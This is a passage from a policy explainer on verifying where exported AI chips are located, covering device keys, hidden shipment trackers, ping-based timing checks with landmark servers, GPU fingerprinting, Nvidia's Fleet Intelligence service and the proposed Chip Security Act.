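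The keys are also at greater risk in an AI chip than in a phone. CNAS warns that makers do not typically design commercial security hardware to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A phone thief might gain a few hundred dollars, whereas someone who extracts an AI chip's key can make a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars appear to be anywhere, and may have help from a government's laboratories. Petrie says that the key is small, sits directly on the chip and is difficult to remove without highly specialised tools. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with a thousand chips would have to extract a thousand keys, unless he found a flaw that all the chips shared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security issue for remote location checks.

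### CSET's four criteria

The most thorough comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It sets four criteria: verifiability (the verifier can test the answer), accuracy (the answer is precise enough for the rule), security (a hostile holder cannot easily falsify the answer) and repeatability (the verifier can run the check again whenever necessary). *Tracking AI Chips* considers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which it divides into GPS-based, topology-based and ping-based methods, much as IAPS and Shao's law journal article *Chip Wall* (2026) do.

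Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. In the table below, CSET rated pings and inspections, and the other ratings are inferences from how each phone technology works.

| Method | Verifiable? | Accurate? | Secure? | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
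| Satellite receiver | No, the verifier sees only the result | Yes, with an antenna outdoors | No | Yes |
| Wi-Fi or mobile positioning | Partly, if a mobile operator measures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bluetooth tag | Weakly | Yes, if phones pass | No | Only if phones pass |
| Ultra-wideband with an anchor | Yes, relative to the anchor | Yes | Only if the anchor cannot move | Yes |
| Device key alone | Yes, for identity | Gives no position | Yes, unless someone extracts the key | Yes |
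| Pings signed with the device key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accuracy ratings make sense only in relation to the export rules. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so any of the phone radios would be more precise when it worked. Twenty miles is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart but usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China. Pings are more secure than the phone radios because a holder can delay a signed reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so he cannot easily make a distant chip seem near. Pings also need no new hardware.

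Inspections would work on AI chips because a person can go and look at them, but a smuggler can deceive that person. The 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas, and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them, test that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. An inspector could also have each server sign a random number on the spot, which a replica with no device key could not do. This test would not have helped in a case CNAS describes, where a smuggler installed 2,400 real chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. An inspection shows where chips are on one day, and frequent inspections are expensive.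 CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

Experts disagree about some of the methods that CSET rejected. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests, in which a buyer must send back particular chips at short notice, as highly effective. CSET considered mail-in inspections, which sound very similar, and judged them not secure enough. The two groups may have had different versions in mind. The method's effectiveness depends largely on whether the notice is too short for a smuggler to bring a chip back from China.

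Pings meet the criteria, but they may not work well. CSET supports them as a source of leads for investigators and a way to raise smugglers' costs, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention.

### Chips in transit and in storage

Pings and attestation both need a chip that is installed, powered and connected, so Avellar and Grunewald expect timing checks to show little during shipping and warehousing. This gap matters because a shell company may ship its servers on to China before anyone has plugged them in, and the checks could not distinguish those servers from ones still in a warehouse.

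Phone-style trackers suit this stage because the conditions that make them fail in a data centre are absent. A tracker has its own battery and radio, and it travels through ports, airports and city streets, where the satellites, mobile towers and passing phones are genuine. If the tracker is well hidden, the holder doesn't know there is anything to shield or deceive.

US authorities already use trackers in this way, as Reuters reported in August 2025 in an article reprinted by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. Five other people in the server business knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the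 outer boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) also reports that agents sometimes use both sizes together, perhaps hoping that a smuggler who finds the obvious tracker will stop looking.

BIS typically takes part, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes do. American investigators have tracked other controlled goods, such as aeroplane parts, for decades. Reuters could not find out when they began using trackers in chip-smuggling cases, or how often they use them. Dell said it knew of no such government programme, and Nvidia said it does not put secret trackers in its products. The account therefore depends on unnamed people, though one of them had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

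Those removals show the main weakness of hidden trackers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), smugglers now routinely check server shipments and sometimes take the trackers out. Publicity makes this worse by alerting more smugglers to the trackers. The law also limits hidden tracking. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* explains that the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent, citing *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled against tracking a suspect by GPS without a valid warrant.

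A seller could instead use trackers openly, as a condition of sale, and carriers already offer them. FedEx's *Secure AI hardware logistics* recommends a sensor for AI hardware that records location, light, humidity, temperature and shocks. A light reading inside a sealed crate suggests that someone has opened it. An honest buyer would have little reason to remove the sensor, so its removal would give investigators a reason to ask questions. However, a sensor could also stop reporting because its battery failed or freight handlers broke it.

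A tracker, hidden or open, usually gives the position of the packaging, which the buyer throws away. To cover the whole journey, a verifier would have to connect the tracker's last position with the first message the chip signs after installation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar check using documents, matching each export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the transport documents and the warehouse's receipts. Suppose a crate of servers reaches Johor, Malaysia, in March, and the buyer has promised to connect them within sixty days. If none of the chips has signed a message by June, an inspector knows which warehouse to visit.

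## How does the timing of network signals show where a chip is?

Once a chip is running and connected, a verifier can send it a message and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Ping-based location verification, one of the two methods that met all of CSET's criteria, combines this timing with the device key, which proves which chip answered. Landmark servers do the timing. They are ordinary computers at places the verifier knows and trusts, and the verifier can rent them in commercial data centres.

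### From a reply time to a distance

A single check has five steps.

1. The landmark server generates a large random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer when the signed number arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the certificate that the maker issued for that chip.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

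Because the number is random, the holder cannot have the chip sign an answer in advance. Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so the server's main processor handles the network messages for them. A design outline from IAPS therefore requires that the main processor only pass on what the chip has signed and never access the key.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, which gives the bound

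d ≤ v·T / 2

where d is the distance from the server to the chip, v the signal speed and T the round-trip time. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 200 × 1 / 2 = 100 km away. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2,000 km away.

Phones use almost the same arithmetic when they measure distance by ultra-wideband radio, but they subtract the time the other device takes to reply. A verifier who subtracted the chip's signing time would be assuming that the holder won't find a faster way to sign. Counting the signing time as travel time is safer. Each millisecond of signing then adds 100 km to the limit, which makes the limit looser but still correct.

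The choice of signal speed involves a similar trade-off. Radio and satellite links carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so a chip whose holder has such a link could be farther away than a limit based on fibre speed allows. Basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, but makes every limit 50% larger.

| Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
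|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km (anywhere on Earth) | 30,000 km (anywhere on Earth) |

After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS expected the stricter limit to often fail to clear honest chips close to a server, perhaps in more than half of cases.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The holder of a chip can easily delay its reply, by sending it along a longer route or holding it back, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could come from a distant chip or a nearby one with a bad connection.

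Bad connections are common. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, because it follows the commercial arrangements between network operators. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement would not rule out any location.

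The verifier must therefore ask a question that a fast reply can answer, which for export rules is usually whether the chip could be in China. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so if signals travel at fibre speed, a chip that answers a server in Seoul within 6 milliseconds cannot be in Qingdao. The test is easier from Singapore, because Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply within 15 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out Hainan.

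IAPS recommends a hard time limit of this kind. Missing the limit doesn't prove that a chip is in China, but it means the verifier can't rule that out. If the chip is where it should be, its holder can usually fix the problem by getting a better connection or letting an inspector in, neither of which would help a smuggler.

### Combining several servers

The timing from one server shows that the chip is somewhere inside a circle. With several servers, the chip must be inside all the circles, and the area where they overlap can be much smaller than any one circle.

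In the outline from IAPS, the chip first contacts one landmark server, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of its claimed location. Each typically sends 20 pings in a row and keeps only the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay. The system repeats the process over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The outline also proposes calibration, in which the landmark servers ping each other across known distances and fit a curve that converts a delay into a maximum distance. The curve accounts for the usual detours and congestion, so it gives a tighter limit than the formula. It is also less secure, because the designers set it to cover only about 95 per cent of the measured pairs. A holder with an unusually direct private line can deliberately keep a chip farther away than the curve allows. The verifier has to choose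 between a loose limit from physics and a tighter one from statistics that a rich smuggler may be able to beat.

Some methods go further and treat each delay as an estimate of the actual distance, but even someone who can only add delay can manipulate these. Slowing the replies to some servers shifts the estimated position away from those servers. IAPS cites Gill and colleagues (2010), who moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km this way, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Adding delay does much less against a verifier who uses delays only to set maximum distances, because longer delays make the circles larger and the real position stays inside them.

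If participants are honest, the method is accurate enough for most export questions. The outline cites a European experiment by Kohls and colleagues (2022) that located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmark servers, and similar results in the United States with 450. This is too coarse to distinguish one large data centre from fifty small ones in the same region, and IAPS considers the method impractical for detecting large clusters if the area of uncertainty is more than several kilometres across. A system meant to report only concentrations would therefore need other evidence that the chips were together.

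### Tests on real chips

Developers have built a prototype of the check on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary, and Transformer reports that it used servers from Google's commercial cloud, which suggests that a verifier would not need to build its own. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also cites working H100 prototypes and puts their accuracy at about 50 miles. None of the three sources reports how many chips the developers tested or how large the errors were. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can do its part in the exchange, which matters because millions of these chips are already in use, but it does not show that the check would catch anyone. Nvidia's commercial service also collects network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*.

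The most detailed public measurement comes from Alpay and Alpay, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026). They acted as a customer who rents a cloud chip and wants to check that it is where the provider claims. They had no access to the chip's security features or device key.

The first measurements were taken outwards from a machine that was supposedly in Sofia, Bulgaria. Of 48 reference points around the world, 30 gave usable times, and the tightest limit placed the machine within 3,168 km of one of them. That ruled out nine of 11 false locations, most of them on other continents, but not Reykjavik.

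They then timed signals travelling inwards, to a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The signals came from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, or probes, that volunteers host. The server did not answer ordinary pings, so the probes timed a connection to one of its open ports instead. Of the 169 probes that got a reply, the researchers discarded one because its time was physically impossible from its registered position. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts the server within 79 km of that probe.

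The same method located an older chip, a V100, much less precisely. Using 167 probes, it placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest useful probe could show only that the machine was within 298 km of it. The difference came from where volunteers happened to keep their probes.

The 44 km figure shows how well timing can work when coverage is good and nobody tries to deceive the probes. However, the probes timed the server's network connection rather than a signed reply from the chip.

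### Relays

A relay is a machine in a permitted country that answers on behalf of a chip somewhere else. It can deceive a verifier who times only the network connection, as in the B200 measurement, because the relay responds immediately and its address looks right.

To detect a relay, the server times the signature. A relay in Malaysia cannot sign the random number, so it has to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the answer while the timer runs. If the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from the southern tip of Malaysia, the round trip adds at least 26 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre, so the signature is valid but arrives too late.

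Close to a border, the detour may be too short to notice. IAPS gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 km apart, so a detour between them adds only a millisecond. A holder there could hide the difference by renting a private line that is faster than the normal internet, which IAPS thinks a determined adversary could easily afford. IAPS proposes a central registry of the site where each chip should be. A smuggler would then need chips legally registered just across the border from where he wants to use them, and those are harder to obtain than chips registered anywhere outside China.

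### Copied keys and GPU fingerprints

Extracting a device key is difficult, but it defeats the timing check completely. If someone copies a chip's key into a computer in Malaysia, that computer can sign the random number immediately, so the reply is fast and the signature is valid even though the chip is running in China.

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by these small differences, which nobody can copy out of it. Their program reveals the differences by making the chip's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it found there, which shows its place in the race. The order varies from chip to chip but stays fairly stable on any one chip, so the list of results serves as a fingerprint.

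If a chip always gave the same fingerprint, the holder could save it and send it again. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which decides which part of each unit is used and how long it waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the maker would run many seeds on it and store the results. A landmark server would later send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the stored result and never use that seed again.

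Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200 chips. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in all. They stored eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs (the 95 per cent confidence interval has a lower bound of 98.5 per cent). In another test on eight chips, 16 different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

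Alpay and Alpay built a different fingerprint, from the time each processing unit takes to reach parts of the chip's memory. It hardly changed during six hours at full load. It also distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 perfectly, but that is easier than telling apart 24 chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay suggest that such a fingerprint would expose a relay, because the relay's own chip could not reproduce it. In their tests, though, they measured the fingerprint and the network timing separately, so a relay could answer the timing probes while the real chip produced its fingerprint in another country.

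Tee and Happel's protocol avoids this by timing the fingerprint itself, but the distance estimate then depends on how fast the program runs. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, more than a hundred times as long as a 20-millisecond round trip. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km. Tee and Happel point out that an adversary could hide a move in such variation, or gain time by running the chip faster than normal.

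Recording the fingerprints would also take about 100 minutes of each chip's time before sale, assuming weekly checks for five years (260 seeds) and eight runs per seed, as in the experiment. That seems affordable for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. The larger doubts are whether fingerprints remain stable for years, through transport and changes of temperature, and whether somebody could simulate a chip well enough to forge one. Tee and Happel say these questions need more research before anyone relies on their method. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a smuggler who had beaten all the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

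### Silent chips

The simplest way for a holder to defeat the check is to disconnect the chip from the outside network, block the messages or refuse to run the software. No timing method can then locate the chip. Chips in a crate or a warehouse don't respond either, so a missing response doesn't necessarily mean the holder is evading the check.

A missing reply is informative only if the verifier knows which chips should be responding, so the registry matters here too. Under the IAPS outline, holders would also report events such as the resale or retirement of a chip. Some chips will normally stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. At that rate, an honest site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 in a year. If 3,000 stopped responding in a week,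 the verifier would need an explanation.

A chip may also fail to reply for an innocent reason, because firewalls normally block messages like the pings from a landmark server. The chip's holder has to let the pings through, which is impossible at a site that keeps its machines off the internet for security. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would let such sites use audits instead, according to the CAIS Action Fund.

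A stronger remedy is to have the chip slow down or stop when it has not passed a check for some time. A chip that did not respond to checks would then be of little use to a smuggler. But a fault in the checking system could also shut down an honest customer's data centre, and IAPS's outline would allow this remedy only after thorough testing. The bill does not require it, and its text specifically rules out interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch. For now, the holder of a chip that did not respond would face a visit or be refused more chips.

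### Too few landmark servers

The formula cannot give a tight limit if the nearest server is far away. A chip 1,500 km from any landmark server needs at least 15 milliseconds for a round trip even on a perfect line, so the best possible result is a circle 3,000 km across. The remedy is to add servers, but not evenly around the world. IAPS thinks several each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, which are far from any restricted country. In East Asia, eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, it would want roughly one for every major city or subregion.

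The servers' network connections matter as well as their number. In some countries, operators route domestic traffic through other countries, which makes a nearby chip look distant. IAPS's outline therefore recommends placing servers in data centres with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use.

Servers near China are the most useful, and also the easiest for Chinese agents to reach. Someone who took control of a server could change the times it reported. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021), who shifted a computed position by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the servers. The outline recommends combining the measurements in a way that still works when a fraction of the servers give false answers, and suggests running the timing software in protected hardware that can attest that nobody has altered it. Spreading the servers over several companies and regions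 would also make it extremely expensive to knock them all out by flooding them with traffic. For data centres right at a border, the outline would add satellite positioning with signed Galileo signals, so that the chip's holder would have a second system to deceive.

### The cost of pings and inspections

IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The software on the chips would add a one-time cost of less than $1 million. IAPS also gives a much lower total of under $1 million for a basic system over several years, so the cost depends heavily on how many servers the verifier wants. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips, since spread over a million chips it comes to $12.50 each.

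Each inspection costs money, so the total cost grows with the number of sites. In CSET's simulation, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his co-authors modelled what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips each should find in more than 10 million scenarios. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of assumptions, but the numbers of chips found come from a model, not a working system. If smugglers learned to consistently defeat a method, it would do worse than the model predicts.

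CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow as more chips go into use, and calls the cost of a system "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. It also recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers, so that chipmakers are not checking up on their own customers. Inspectors would visit sites where chips had stopped responding or had begun to respond too slowly.

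## Who collects chip locations today, and what do they see?

Nobody yet runs the independent checking service that CSET recommends. Nvidia gathers locations from customers who install its monitoring software, Google reportedly tracks the chips in its own data centres, and BIS relies on audits and inspections. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

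### What the Chip Security Act requires

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (Reuters, 2025) reported that it would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location before they could export it. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives chipmakers more flexibility. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clause, which would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as China.

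A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Pings would qualify, as would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists written assurances from companies. The bill requires only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department chooses, so the department could carry it out without tracking chips, although the press usually calls it a tracking bill.

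Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the word "periodic" because inspections on a regular schedule give a smuggler time to prepare the building. Nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice for this reason. The worry is reasonable, since the Malaysian data centre held 2,400 real chips just long enough for an inspection. But periodic visits can also be unannounced, and Commerce could require them to be in its own rules. Rehman also complains that the deadlines have grown longer since the 2025 version and suspects industry pressure. The deadlines are upper limits, so the department could move faster.

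Another phrase in the clause may matter more, because it lets Commerce require only "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If officials decide that pings were not feasible on that day, they can settle for audits. The argument over feasibility is therefore partly about what the law would require.

The clause covers chips that cross a border or change hands abroad. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and it seems not to cover chips that were already abroad and never move again, which may include many of the chips now in use in Asia.

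The mechanism determines who would hold the location data. In an audit, the inspector keeps a list of serial numbers, while with a written assurance, the company keeps the data. With pings, the operator of the landmark servers would have a record of every check. The Chip Security Act would also require chip makers to share credible information about possible diversion with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That duty covers suspicious cases, not the routine position of every chip. The bill also tells Commerce to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

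Under the bill, a diverted chip would keep running. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor and former particle physicist, wants stricter rules. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was planning a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), he now intends to introduce a proposal next year that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

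### The route through the defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so supporters tried to add the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Measures added this way can still be removed late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

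This time the supporters did better. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package on December 3, 2026. Two related bills went in with it, one to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and one on chipmaking equipment. Her anonymous sources said that all three had changed very little and that the package would come out within days. As of early December, Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it. If the bill becomes law that month, the one-year deadline will fall in December 2027.

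A scandal partly explains the timing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia has already built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where chips are. It consists of an agent, which is a small program on each server, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Once the customer installs the agent and enrols it with a code from its Nvidia account, the server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. The agent can read data from the server but cannot change its settings, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can check what it sends. Most of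 the data concern temperature, power use, faults and how busy the chips are, because Nvidia designed the service to help operators keep data centres running.

The customer can also download an inventory. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a page of technical documentation, lists what it contains for every server:

- the number, type and serial numbers of the chips
- the server's public and private internet addresses
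- the dates on which the server joined and left the service
- the result of the latest integrity check, which uses the attestation described earlier
- the city, region, country, latitude and longitude

That is much more than lawmakers have asked for. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to.

Nvidia does not explain in this documentation how it gets the coordinates. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, people familiar with the project described software that estimates a chip's country from how long its server takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. This resembles ping-based location verification, but it could expose a relay only if Nvidia times a signed answer from the chip itself and not just the agent's messages.

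The report's precision is also misleading. Nvidia's sample entry places a server in Baltimore and gives its coordinates to four decimal places, which implies an accuracy of about ten metres. The point is about 27 km south of the city centre. The entry is only an illustration, but the real report has no field for a margin of error either, whereas the reported location of a lost AirTag includes one.

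Three parties can see some of this:

| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| The operator of the data centre | Every enrolled server, with its location and history |
| Nvidia | The data that agents send to its cloud service, and the results of the daily integrity checks |
| BIS | The inventory a customer produces for an audit, which Nvidia can sign |

It is unclear how much of the location data Nvidia's own staff look at. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company does not automatically receive locations from every customer that uses the software. This seems to conflict with the service keeping the inventories on Nvidia's systems. Perhaps Nvidia blocks its compliance staff from viewing customers' accounts. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, which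 suggests that BIS does not receive the data directly and has to ask for it.

Nvidia added signed reports in version 1.5 of the software, according to its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the customer has not edited the file since Nvidia's service produced it, but does not show that the reported location is correct.

The holder keeps a good deal of control. Nvidia's *Usage* guide shows that an operator can withdraw a server from the service, after which the agent stops sending data. The operator can also type in the server's "compute zone", a label for its site or region, so a zone called Kuala Lumpur is the customer's claim, not a measured location. The inventory records the date of each withdrawal, so an auditor who asked for the past six months would see, for example, that 300 servers left the service in April. That record may not last, because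 the service keeps data for 365 days by default and the customer can change that period.

Coverage of older chips is weaker. The service now accepts the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, but without attestation. For an A100 or H100, the auditor has to rely on reports from software on the holder's own server.

### From option to requirement

When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it called the service optional and said that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". That statement is consistent with how the service works, since it locates a server through software that the customer installs. Nvidia made the service free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026. Early users included Lambda, an American cloud company.

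By November Nvidia was using access to its chips as leverage. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, the day before Huang was due at the first of two hearings in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

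TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not explain how the company would check locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties.

Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That total includes the chips of American customers like Lambda, so the number covered in countries where diversion is likely must be smaller, and Nvidia has not published it. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 chips.

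The new rule would apply to a company like Megaspeed, which rents out computing from Singapore. It would do little about shell companies, which are not cloud providers and may never plug the servers in. Nvidia still depends on certificates and visits to check on these buyers. According to GZERO Media, buyers of Nvidia's high-end servers must certify how and where they use them and accept inspections in person, but Nvidia and Super Micro often leave the inspections to local sales staff, who have an incentive to make the next sale. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Huang said of Megaspeed in November that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips. Nvidia's count was about 50,000 lower than the number Megaspeed had imported, so counting the chips on site evidently does not show where the others went.

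Honest customers will bear some of the burden. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He said vetted buyers there now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", referring mainly to the November export rules, which require a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. He was happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help his customers get approval, which may be the strongest reason for buyers to install it.

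### Google and its own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats a May 2025 Reuters report in which two people said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks TPUs across all its data centres to protect against theft and other security breaches. Their account doesn't include the tracking method or its accuracy.

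Google's case is given a lot of weight as evidence that tracking works. It shows that a large company finds the location of its chips worth knowing and can collect it at scale. But Google owns the chips, the buildings and the network, and it wants the chips to be found. It can install whatever software it likes and trust the data it gets back. A maker checking on chips it has sold to a stranger has none of these advantages, so Google's experience is better evidence of what the software costs than of how well it would resist a smuggler.

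### The argument over feasibility and cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology and chip trade groups have also argued that location checks need years of further review and should be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires them. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the industry opposes the deployment that would test the checks. It also quotes Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

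In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, this went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Foster added that the representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The remark is weak evidence by itself, because Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was describing a private conversation. Nvidia's announcement on November 30 is better evidence, because the company can hardly maintain that reporting locations is infeasible after declaring that it would make foreign cloud companies report where their chips are.

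The two sides mean different things by "feasible," however. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can collect locations from customers who agree to run its software. The bill calls for reliable verification of whether anyone has diverted a chip, including chips whose holders do everything they can to evade verification. No public test, including those of the H100 prototypes, has shown how many determined smugglers such a system would catch, so the industry's description of it as "untested" is fair on this point. That is a reason to start with a trial rather than do nothing, and Commerce could run one within the year the bill allows.

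The industry's argument about cost is weaker. Landmark servers would cost little compared with the chips they check, and Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away. That leaves the time that resellers and cloud companies spend on compliance and the sales they might lose to delay, which nobody seems to have measured. Nvidia also argues that the checks would achieve little even if they worked. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. Epoch AI's central estimate of diversion, including undetected cases, is about a third of that capacity.

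### Small numbers of chips

None of these schemes withholds locations until a set number of chips are in one place. Fleet Intelligence reports even a single server, and the one in Nvidia's sample entry has only four chips. The customer can filter an inventory by zone, group, tag or date, but not by a minimum number of chips. Because each entry includes the number of chips, Nvidia could easily add such a filter and show BIS only the large sites, but its cloud service would still hold the locations of the small ones.

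Google reportedly tracks its TPUs in all its data centres, and the reports don't suggest that it leaves out the small ones. The Chip Security Act applies to "any" covered chip, so it would be hard to reconcile with a system that did not report small groups. If a smuggler took twelve chips to Shenzhen, the mechanism required by the Act would have to be able to reveal that, as far as practicable, and a system that reported only groups of a thousand or more could not.

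## How many chips in one place count as a large concentration?

The right threshold depends on what the verifier wants to catch. The Chip Security Act would apply to a single diverted chip, but a government worried about the training of very powerful models might care only about clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

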